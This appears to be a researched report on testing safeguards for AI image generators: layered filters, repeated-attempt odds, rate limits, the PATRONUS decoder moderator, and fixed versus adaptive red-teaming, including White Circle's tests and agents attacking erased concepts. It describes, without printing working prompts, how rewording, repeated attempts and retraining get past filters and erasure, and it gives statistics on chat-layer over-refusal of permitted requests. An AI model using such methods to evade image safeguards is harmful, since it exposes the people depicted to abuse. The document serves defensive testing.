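| Layers in use | Forbidden pictures shown, standard mode | Forbidden pictures shown, thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt layer only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Image layer only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% |

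In thinking mode, the model drew less than a third as many forbidden pictures as in standard mode, but the filters missed a share of them more than three times as large, so about as many got through. The model probably turned the obvious requests into harmless pictures and still drew the ones whose harm is harder to recognise, which are also the hardest for a filter to catch. Thinking mode therefore seems to have removed mostly pictures that the filters would have caught anyway. It still helps users, who get a harmless picture where standard mode would have refused.

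In thinking mode, the filters' recall fell from 96.1% to 87.5%, but the final result was no worse, so recall alone would give a developer the wrong impression. A developer also can't estimate the effect of a new layer by multiplying its miss rate by that of the existing system. That calculation assumes the filters' recall stayed at 96.1%, in which case only about 0.26% of pictures would have been forbidden and shown.

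### Repeated attempts

In standard mode, 27 of the 3,112 prompts gave a forbidden picture that both layers missed. A service could report this as 99.1% safe outputs, which is how OpenAI presents it. But someone who wants a forbidden picture can try more than once. If every attempt has the same independent chance, the probability of at least one such picture in n attempts is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{27}{3112}\Big)^n$$

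This is about 8% for 10 attempts, 35% for 50 and 58% for 100. The result is sensitive to the test prompts. On the set that OpenAI later used for Images 2.5, the rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, which would give about 56% after 50 attempts.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A prompt filter usually returns the same result for the same prompt, so repeating a refused request gains little. But if a prompt passes, the model may generate a different image each time, and the output filter has to check every one. Failures therefore probably cluster on certain prompts.

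If 2% of prompts had a 43.4% chance of getting a forbidden picture through and the rest had none, the average failure rate would be the same as in OpenAI's test, but a user's chance of success would depend on which prompts they tried. Repeating one randomly chosen prompt 50 times would give about a 2% chance of success, while trying 50 different prompts would give about 35%. Once a user had found one of the weak prompts, five more attempts with it would give a 94% chance of another forbidden picture.

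Users also learn from refusals, which makes them more likely to succeed than someone choosing prompts at random. But OpenAI's test counted any forbidden picture, while a real user may want a particular one. The test also didn't include suspensions, which can end a series of attempts early.

The calculation suggests that a service should limit attempts over a long period. A limit of ten pictures a day only spreads 50 attempts over five days. A limit on refused requests is more precise, because it barely affects people who make many harmless pictures, but the count has to carry over from one day to the next. It also has to cover linked accounts, or someone could make the same 50 attempts by using ten accounts for five each.

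Rate limits do less to reduce the total number of forbidden pictures. If 1,000 people each make ten adversarial attempts, at OpenAI's failure rate they would get about 87 forbidden pictures, although each person has only an 8% chance of getting one. To reduce the total, the developer has to look for patterns across accounts to find the prompts that get through, then improve the filters.

The filters supply much of the evidence for account review. In standard mode, the layers caught 658 forbidden pictures and missed 27, or about 24 caught for each one missed. In thinking mode, they caught only 7 for each one missed. Many adversarial requests in that mode also produced a harmless picture, so an output filter had nothing to block. A service that relies on a safer model should therefore log the requests that the model altered, or its reviewers will have less evidence.

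Filters also refuse permitted requests, so the service can give more weight to serious categories and to closely related requests made in quick succession, and have a person review the account before suspending it.

### The cost of another layer

The Images 2.0 card doesn't report how many permitted requests the filters blocked. OpenAI published such figures in 2025 for the image generator built into GPT-4o. In that system, the chat model could refuse before calling the image generator, and separate filters checked the prompt and the finished image. OpenAI tested the filters alone, then with the chat model's refusals added.

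The addendum reports two rates. The safe rate is the share of cases without a forbidden output. Correct compliance is the share in which the system didn't wrongly refuse a permitted request. OpenAI measured both on conversations written by outside testers, conversations generated automatically, and text prompts meant to reflect real use.

| Test set | Safe rate, filters only | Safe rate, chat refusals added | Correct compliance, filters only | Correct compliance, chat refusals added |
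|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automatically generated | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Reflecting real use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

In the outside testers' conversations, the extra layer cut unsafe results by about a third, from 45 to 29 per 1,000, but raised wrongful refusals from 59 to 144 per 1,000. If both rates refer to the same conversations, the system wrongly refused about five more requests for each unsafe result it prevented. In the automatically generated conversations, the ratio was more than eleven to one.

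On prompts that reflected real use, the extra layer added far fewer wrongful refusals, only three per 1,000 prompts. It also prevented just three unsafe results per 1,000, about 4% of the unsafe results. Conversations from adversarial tests probably contain many borderline requests, which a cautious chat model tends to refuse, whereas everyday requests are easier to judge. Developers therefore need to measure over-refusal on ordinary traffic as well as on hard cases.

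The loss in correct compliance also varies by subject. In the outside testers' conversations about erotic content, chat refusals raised the safe rate from 0.971 to 0.979 and lowered correct compliance from 0.912 to 0.884. This loss was much smaller than the loss across all subjects, but the safety gain was also half as large.

Developers sometimes accept more false positives on purpose. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator, it barred users from editing uploaded realistic pictures of children, and it tuned the classifier that identified these pictures to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled that way showed something else. It recognised only 78% of the realistic pictures of adults. A young-looking adult could therefore be unable to edit a photograph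 of herself, but she could still use the rest of the service.

### Platforms that host open models

Filters around a model protect only the services that use those filters. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, also lets them run small web applications called Spaces. Users send a prompt or picture to a model running on a server, and each Space's developer chooses whether to add filters.

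In June 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics examined the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. It uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked in plain words for an undressed version. Seven of the nine leading models complied (AI Forensics, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the finished picture. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026).

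Most of the Spaces apparently had no filters, so these results provide little evidence about how well filters resist adversarial prompts. They do show that a safeguard that works in a laboratory has no effect if developers don't install it. Even a simple filter might have stopped requests this direct.

To see what people asked for, the nonprofit also set up its own Spaces that recorded requests without producing pictures. These Spaces received more than 1,000 prompts and uploads in seven days, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. AI Forensics also found that 6.7% targeted a minor. Visitors to an unfamiliar image-editing Space are not typical of image-generator users, so these shares shouldn't be applied to a service like ChatGPT.

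They do change the argument about over-refusal for the Spaces themselves. Multiplying the two shares gives about 61% of all requests. If all of those were forbidden, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% over-refusal rate would correctly refuse about 549 of 1,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 20. Around 3% of its refusals would be mistakes, compared with 98% for the same filter when one request in a thousand is forbidden. A platform could therefore use much stricter filters on such Spaces than a general service could.

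AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to filter prompts and scan pictures across the platform, so that protection doesn't depend on each developer. In August 2026, it also built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce sexual pictures of this kind. Testing a model's behaviour can reveal more than reading its description. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han (2026) found seemingly harmless text-to-image models whose unsafe behaviour appeared only under systematic testing. In July, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face citing reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and was working on it.

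Platform filters would not affect people who download a model and run it themselves. The platform can refuse to host that model, but copies may already exist elsewhere. For these users, the safeguard has to be part of the model.

### A moderator inside the weights

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, tried to build an output filter that a user can't simply switch off. They put it into the decoder, the network that turns the finished latent into pixels. A user can delete a separate filter and still generate images, but removing the decoder leaves the model unable to produce any.

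The team retrained the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw permitted latents normally and turn forbidden ones into an almost blank picture. Let z_p be the latent of a permitted picture x_p, and z_f the latent of a forbidden one. Apart from the weights on the two terms, the training objective is

$$\min_D\ \|D(z_p)-x_p\|^2+\|F(D(z_f))-F(0)\|^2$$

Here 0 is a black picture, and F stands for the features an image-recognition network extracts from a picture. The team compared features because forcing every pixel to black did more damage to permitted pictures. The training also used latents from the denoiser, which differ somewhat from those of real pictures. The decoder never receives the prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the user named the forbidden content or described it indirectly.

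Further training could still teach the decoder to draw such pictures again. Patronus prepares for this with a version of adversarial training. At each round, the software makes a copy of the protected network and briefly trains the copy on forbidden pictures, as an attacker might. It then adjusts the protected network so that the retrained copy still fails to draw them. If T(θ) stands for the weights after this simulated retraining, the objective is

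$$\min_\theta\ \gamma\,L_{\text{refuse}}\big(T(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

L_refuse is small if the retrained copy still produces nothing recognisable from forbidden inputs, and L_keep is small if the protected network still handles permitted inputs well. The software adjusts γ and λ during training to balance the two aims. The team also hardened the denoiser this way, so the model has two protected parts.

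The Patronus evaluation used sexual prompts from I2P and two collections of adversarial prompts. A prompt counted as a successful attack if human evaluators found at least one of five pictures unsafe. The table compares Patronus with the original model, ESD, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers removed explicit pictures from its training data.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | ESD | Patronus |
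|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| I2P | 40% | 32% | 9% | 3% |
| Adversarial, first collection | 47% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Adversarial, second collection | 85% | 21% | 28% | 1% |

Image quality for everyday captions fell only slightly, with an FID of 23.6 compared with 23.4 for the original model. About 1% of these harmless prompts triggered the safeguard.

Patronus differed most from ESD after retraining. When Li, Pang and colleagues trained the protected models on 200 forbidden pictures with captions, ESD lost its protection after one or two steps, while Patronus kept producing pictures with almost no relation to the forbidden prompts. The team also tested the decoder and the denoiser separately, assuming an attacker had already disabled the other, and each still resisted retraining.

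In the team's tests, this resistance held with fewer than 2,000 forbidden pictures and 500 training steps, but beyond that the model occasionally produced unsafe content. The team estimates that breaking Patronus takes ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation as breaking earlier defences. That is still a small amount of training. ESD takes 1,000 steps, so anyone able to erase a concept with it could probably exceed the limit Patronus was tested to.

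Users of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can replace the parts Patronus protects with the public originals, just as they can replace a hardened text encoder. Patronus is therefore more useful for a new model whose developer has never released an unprotected version. Even then, it can only delay someone willing to retrain the model, and the developer won't see the attempts.

### Matching safeguards to users

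A safeguard that is enough for one group of users can be irrelevant to another. A developer can start from what each group can change or repeat, then choose layers that the group can't avoid.

| User | Access | Most useful safeguards | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes ordinary requests | Text prompts to a hosted service | Prompt filter with few wrongful refusals, plus an output filter for content nobody requested | Mistakes on permitted requests |
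| Keeps trying after refusals | Text prompts to a hosted service | Prompt and output filters that cover the same subjects, limits on refused requests, account review | New accounts and prompts that others have shared |
| Edits photographs of other people | Uploads to a hosted service | Joint check of upload and prompt, output filter, broad rules on sexual edits | The service can't verify consent |
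| Uses someone else's application | A model running on a hosting platform | Filters run by the platform and automatic tests of each application | Copies that run elsewhere |
| Runs a downloaded model without changing its weights | White-box, but little skill or effort | Filtered training data, concept erasure, a moderator built into the decoder | Concepts that the developer overlooked |
| Retrains a downloaded model | White-box, with forbidden pictures and computing power | Filtered training data and resistance to retraining, or a decision not to release the weights | Enough training can restore or add the concept |

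## Testing whether the safeguards hold

A developer who has combined several safeguards still needs to test whether the combination works on their own service. Before counting failures, they need to decide what a failure is and who is trying to cause one.

### Defining the failure and the user

The developer first defines which pictures count as failures, precisely enough for two people to reach the same verdict. "No umbrellas", for example, doesn't settle whether parasols or cocktail umbrellas count. The developer also has to specify whether the failure is drawing the picture or showing it to the user. In its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI sorted adversarial prompts by three outcomes: the model drew a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked the request, or the user would have received a forbidden picture. Only the last counts as a failure, but the other two show whether the model or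 the safeguards prevented it.

The tester then decides whether the simulated user can type prompts, upload pictures, call the model from a program, or change its weights. Even two routes to the same hosted model can give different results. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) describes two models, one of them ChatGPT Images 2.0, that refused to make identity documents for minors in their consumer apps but made them through the developer interface (API). AI or Not sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, so it has an interest in alarming results. Still, a tester who used only the apps would have missed this failure. The test record should therefore name the route, the model version and any active account limits.

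### Three sets of prompts

The ordinary set should resemble real user prompts, including their writing style. It shows how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests and how often the model adds an unrequested umbrella. The borderline set contains permitted requests close to the banned subject, such as tents, lampshades and rainy streets. The adversarial set contains requests for umbrellas worded to get past the safeguards. A service with users in several regions also needs prompts whose harm depends on local meaning, like those in CuRSE-Bench.

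The tester should report the three sets separately. Suppose 0.2% of ordinary prompts and 10% of adversarial ones produce an umbrella. A test with nine ordinary prompts for each adversarial one would give a combined failure rate of 1.18%, while an even mix would give 5.1% with the same safeguards.

The size of each set limits what a good result can prove. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

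$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A system that passes all 300 test prompts could still have a failure rate of about 1%. Much rarer failures can be found only by monitoring after release, because testing for them beforehand would take too many images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. At that volume, a fault that affected one image in a million would produce about 4,000 bad images a week, but a tester would need some 3 million images without a failure to rule it out.

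### Checking the judge

People can't look at every picture in a large test, so an automated judge is usually used to identify the ones that break the rules. Before relying on it, the tester has several people label a sample independently, settles their disagreements, and compares the judge's labels with the final human labels. Overall agreement is a poor measure because, if 2% of the pictures are forbidden, a judge that passes everything matches the human labels 98% of the time.

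The tester needs two separate numbers: the share s of forbidden pictures that the judge flags, and the share f of allowed pictures that it flags by mistake. If v is the true share of forbidden pictures, the judge will report

$$o=s\,v+f\,(1-v),\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

With v = 1%, s = 90% and f = 1%, the judge flags 1.89% of pictures as failures, and more than half of those are harmless. The second formula can correct this only if the tester knows f accurately. Three mistakes in 300 allowed pictures are compatible with an f anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, and at the upper end the formula gives a negative failure rate. It is safer to have people check every flagged picture, since there are few of them, along with a random sample of the rest.

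Repeating the automated judgement, as the grader for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card did, reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge made independent mistakes in 10% of its verdicts, a majority of nine verdicts would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But if it always mistakes a certain kind of parasol for a lampshade, the majority verdict will contain the same mistake.

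### Counting a series of attempts

To find out whether failures cluster on a few prompts, the tester can generate n pictures for each prompt. If c of them are forbidden, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one forbidden picture is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose the tester makes 20 pictures for each of ten prompts, and 10% of all the pictures show an umbrella. If every prompt produced two umbrella pictures, five pictures picked at random from one prompt's 20 would have a 45% chance of including at least one. If a single prompt produced all 20 umbrella pictures, the chance for a randomly chosen prompt would be 10%, however many of its pictures were picked. The same overall rate can therefore come from a general weakness or from one bad prompt that needs fixing.

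This calculation applies only when a user repeats the same prompt. To measure how often users succeed when they learn from refusals, the developer has to let testers change their prompts, with the account rules switched on, and record the share who succeed within a fixed number of attempts. If the developer also records which layer stopped each request, it can calculate recall by layer.

### Measuring the harm to permitted pictures

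The ordinary and borderline sets measure over-refusal, which OpenAI's published safety table for Images 2.5 doesn't because it covers only adversarial prompts. A system that refuses none of 600 ordinary prompts probably has an over-refusal rate below 0.5%.

Safeguards that alter the text embedding or the weights can also damage a picture without refusing the request. Testers can find this damage by generating two pictures from each permitted prompt with the same starting noise, one without the safeguard and one with it, and asking people whether the safeguarded picture contains everything the prompt describes. Prompts from the borderline set are the most informative for this test.

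### Retesting with fixed and adaptive prompts

A test result applies only to the model and safeguards tested. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 and lists a new system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page. The new version can make short animations, which a test built for still pictures doesn't cover. An umbrella might appear in a single frame, or each frame might be acceptable while the sequence is not. A developer therefore has to update the definition of a failure as well as rerun the old prompts.

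A fixed test reruns the old prompts on both versions of the system, so a change in the result comes from the system or from chance, not from harder prompts. But the test becomes easier over time because developers train filters on known failures. If a service blocks all 100 umbrella prompts in its test set, its failure rate on that set falls to zero, even if slightly reworded prompts still produce umbrellas.

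In June 2026, an innocuous ChatGPT request produced disturbing pictures. OpenAI added safeguards against that type of prompt after the BBC contacted the company. Researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, found that small changes to the prompt still led to disturbing pictures, according to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Retesting only the original wording could have made the problem look solved.

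In an adaptive test, the tester responds to the defence, as a persistent user would. The difference can be written in terms of a function S(x), which is 1 if prompt x produces a forbidden picture and 0 if it doesn't. A fixed test averages S over a list chosen in advance. An adaptive test asks whether the tester can find any x with S(x) = 1 within a budget of B attempts:

$$A_{\text{fixed}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(x_i),\qquad A_{\text{adaptive}}=P\Big(\max_{j\le B}S(x_j)=1\Big)$$

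In the second formula, each x_j may depend on the results of earlier attempts, so the outcome depends on the tester's skill and budget as well as the safeguard. A developer needs both fixed and adaptive tests. The developer can add successful prompts from the adaptive test to the next fixed set to check whether a repair still works, but they are no longer good evidence of how the safeguard handles unfamiliar prompts.

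### What agents found in erased models

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how many erasure failures simpler tests miss. The researchers used ESD to erase ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Language-model agents tested each resulting model over ten rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. The researchers compared the agents with five other automated tests, including a simple one in which GPT-5 wrote adversarial prompts directly. Every test produced 100 pictures per concept, and the table shows the share in which an automated judge found the erased concept.

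| Erased concept | GPT-5's prompts | Best of the four other tests | Agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airplane | 56% | 95% | 80% |
| Bird | 8% | 92% | 92% |
| Dog | 52% | 90% | 60% |
| Andy Warhol's style | 1% | 30% | 40% |
| Pablo Picasso's style | 0% | 14% | 25% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 57% | 90% |
| Mickey Mouse | 0% | 11% | 20% |
| Superman | 0% | 12% | 17% |
| Nudity | 7% | 84% | 67% |
| Violence | 2% | 69% | 20% |

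A developer who relied on GPT-5's prompts would have concluded that four of the concepts were gone. The agents then found Van Gogh's style, one of the erased concepts, in 90 of 100 pictures.

The agents averaged 51.1%, compared with 12.6% for GPT-5's prompts. The paper reports an average of 45.9% for the best rival, but the ten results printed for that rival average 48.9%, so the agents' lead is smaller than reported. The agents also did much worse than some older tests on nudity and violence, the two concepts that matter most for a safeguard. Using the most successful test for each concept would give an average of 62%, so a developer learns more from several different tests than from the one with the best average.

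Stronger erasure seemed to help, but some of the apparent robustness came from test programs that failed to run. After 200 epochs of ESD training, 68% of the agents' test ideas revealed the concept in at least one of ten pictures, and after 500 epochs 39% did. The figure was 57% for UCE and 34% for MACE, another erasure method. The agents had to write a program for each idea, and a program that failed to run was counted as if the concept had stayed hidden. Only 71% of the tests ran after 500 epochs of ESD, and 73% with MACE. Among the tests that ran, roughly 55% revealed the concept after 500 epochs of ESD and 47% with MACE, compared with 74% after 200 epochs of ESD and 57% with UCE.

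These figures don't predict how a hosted service would perform, because the models had no prompt or output filter and the agents could try things other than prompts, which a user with text-only access can't. The test is cheap for a developer, though. Xue and colleagues put the cost at about 19 US cents per successful test idea, and the agents usually found a first failure within four rounds.

### Two results for the same OpenAI model

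In autumn 2026, a fixed test and an adaptive one gave opposite impressions of OpenAI's new image models. OpenAI found slightly fewer failures with GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, one of the two models in Images 2.5, than with Images 2.0. White Circle, the security company whose researchers had got explicit pictures past several hosted systems, found more than twice as many. EURweb gives White Circle's results for five models:

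| Model | Attempts that produced nudity |
|---|---:|
| DALL-E 3 | 13.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |

The widely reported rate of 13% matches the result for DALL-E 3, an older model. The three models in this table from the original study average only 8.7%.

OpenAI's results cover all its image policies. The next table gives the share of prompts in its test for which the user would have seen a forbidden picture, overall and in four of the nine categories. Sunburst is the other model in Images 2.5.

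| Category | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 1.93% | 0.64% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 3.27% | 2.86% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

White Circle tested only nudity, but that alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because OpenAI's figure for sexual content also fell, from 2.07% to 1.04% with Flare.

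The scoring rules differ too. OpenAI recorded one outcome per prompt, whereas White Circle counted an attempt as successful if at least one of three pictures broke the rule. Flare's rate of 7.8% per attempt could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% of pictures (one forbidden picture per successful attempt) to 7.8% (three per successful attempt) broke the rule. For GPT-Image-2, the range is 1.1% to 3.3%. OpenAI's 2.07% for sexual content falls within GPT-Image-2's range, but its 1.04% for Flare is well below Flare's. The rate per picture could have fallen between GPT-Image-2 and Flare only if successful attempts usually gave three forbidden pictures with GPT-Image-2 and just one with Flare, which seems unlikely.

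The two tests may also have accessed the models differently. White Circle called a public API, according to Infobae, while OpenAI tested its complete safety system. If the API applied weaker checks than OpenAI's test did, both results could be correct. This might explain why White Circle's rates are higher, but it would explain the rise between models only if the difference in checks had grown.

The most likely explanation is the choice of prompts. OpenAI gave every model the same fixed set, while White Circle used an automated test that adapts. Flare may be slightly better at handling the kinds of prompt OpenAI already knew about and still be easier to beat for somebody who looks for new ones. OpenAI's own figures fit this. Flare produced a harmless picture for 79.4% of the prompts, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0. Of the remaining prompts, 6.8% got a forbidden picture through, compared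 with 6.6%. The small overall improvement therefore came from more harmless pictures rather than better blocking, and an adaptive tester drops the prompts that give harmless pictures.

OpenAI's test was also too small to settle the question for sexual content. The smallest set that fits the published percentages has 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0, two for Flare and one for Sunburst. OpenAI compared the models with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If b prompts failed only with the new model and c only with the old one, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is

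$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\,2^{-(b+c)}$$

when b and c differ. The usual standard for a significant difference is p < 0.05. With a set of this size, even a new model with no failures would have missed it, because b = 0 and c = 4 give p = 0.125. A rise as steep as White Circle's would have turned four failures into nine or ten, and nine could not have reached significance either. The best case, b = 5 and c = 0, gives p = 0.0625. OpenAI's finding of no significant difference therefore can't rule out a large change in either direction. The extremism figures are weaker still. They fit a set of only 39 prompts, and no failures in 39 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

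White Circle's figures are also uncertain. A rise from 3.3% to 7.8% would probably not be chance with 1,000 independent attempts per model, but could easily be chance with 100. Attempts that follow the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than independent ones. Both teams also relied on imperfect judges. White Circle calibrated its criteria against human reviewers, according to EURweb, and OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors. At failure rates of one or two per cent, a few wrong labels could reverse the models' ranking.

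OpenAI and Google did not initially answer Ars Technica's questions about the results, watson reports. Infobae reports that White Circle told some AI laboratories about its findings through shared contacts. White Circle has suggested that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers put new abilities ahead of security. It has not shown that either is the cause, and changes in the filters could also be responsible.

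White Circle's result is good evidence that a determined tester could still get nudity out of both companies' newer models, and some evidence that this had become easier. It doesn't show that ordinary users get more forbidden pictures, or how OpenAI's other policies held up. OpenAI's result shows no sign of a general decline on known kinds of prompt, but is little evidence about new ones. Running both sets of prompts through the old and new models, by the same route and with the same judge, would show which difference between the tests matters. White Circle's Dmitrii Kharlapenko told reporters that such tests have no agreed minimum standards. White Circle wants governments to require independent testing. A security company might profit from that requirement, but the disagreement between the two results is still a good argument for it.

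### Pictures that testers may not create

Developers can't test safeguards against child sexual abuse material by having testers try to produce it and counting the results, because a successful test would create an illegal picture, even if the aim was to repair a safeguard. In November 2025, the UK government announced a change to the law that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to test models' safeguards against this material. Companies and researchers without that authorisation would still be unable to run such tests legally, even with good intentions.

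Other tests have to use harmless substitutes. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* examines whether removing children from the training data prevents a model from combining them with other content. The researchers trained models on filtered versions of two public collections of captioned pictures and used "child wearing glasses" as the forbidden combination. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child with glasses, how old the child seemed, and whether the picture looked like a photograph.

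A substitute of this kind can show that a safeguard fails to stop a model from combining two concepts. If the safeguard passes, the result is harder to interpret, because the real combination may be easier or harder for the model to generate than the harmless one. The substitute also can't measure the recall of an output filter trained to recognise abuse material, since the test pictures contain none.

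In the European Union, bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers offering image models there should define forbidden outputs using the wording of the bans as well as their own content policies. If the legal definition is broader than a provider's policy, a system could pass every internal test and still produce images the law forbids.
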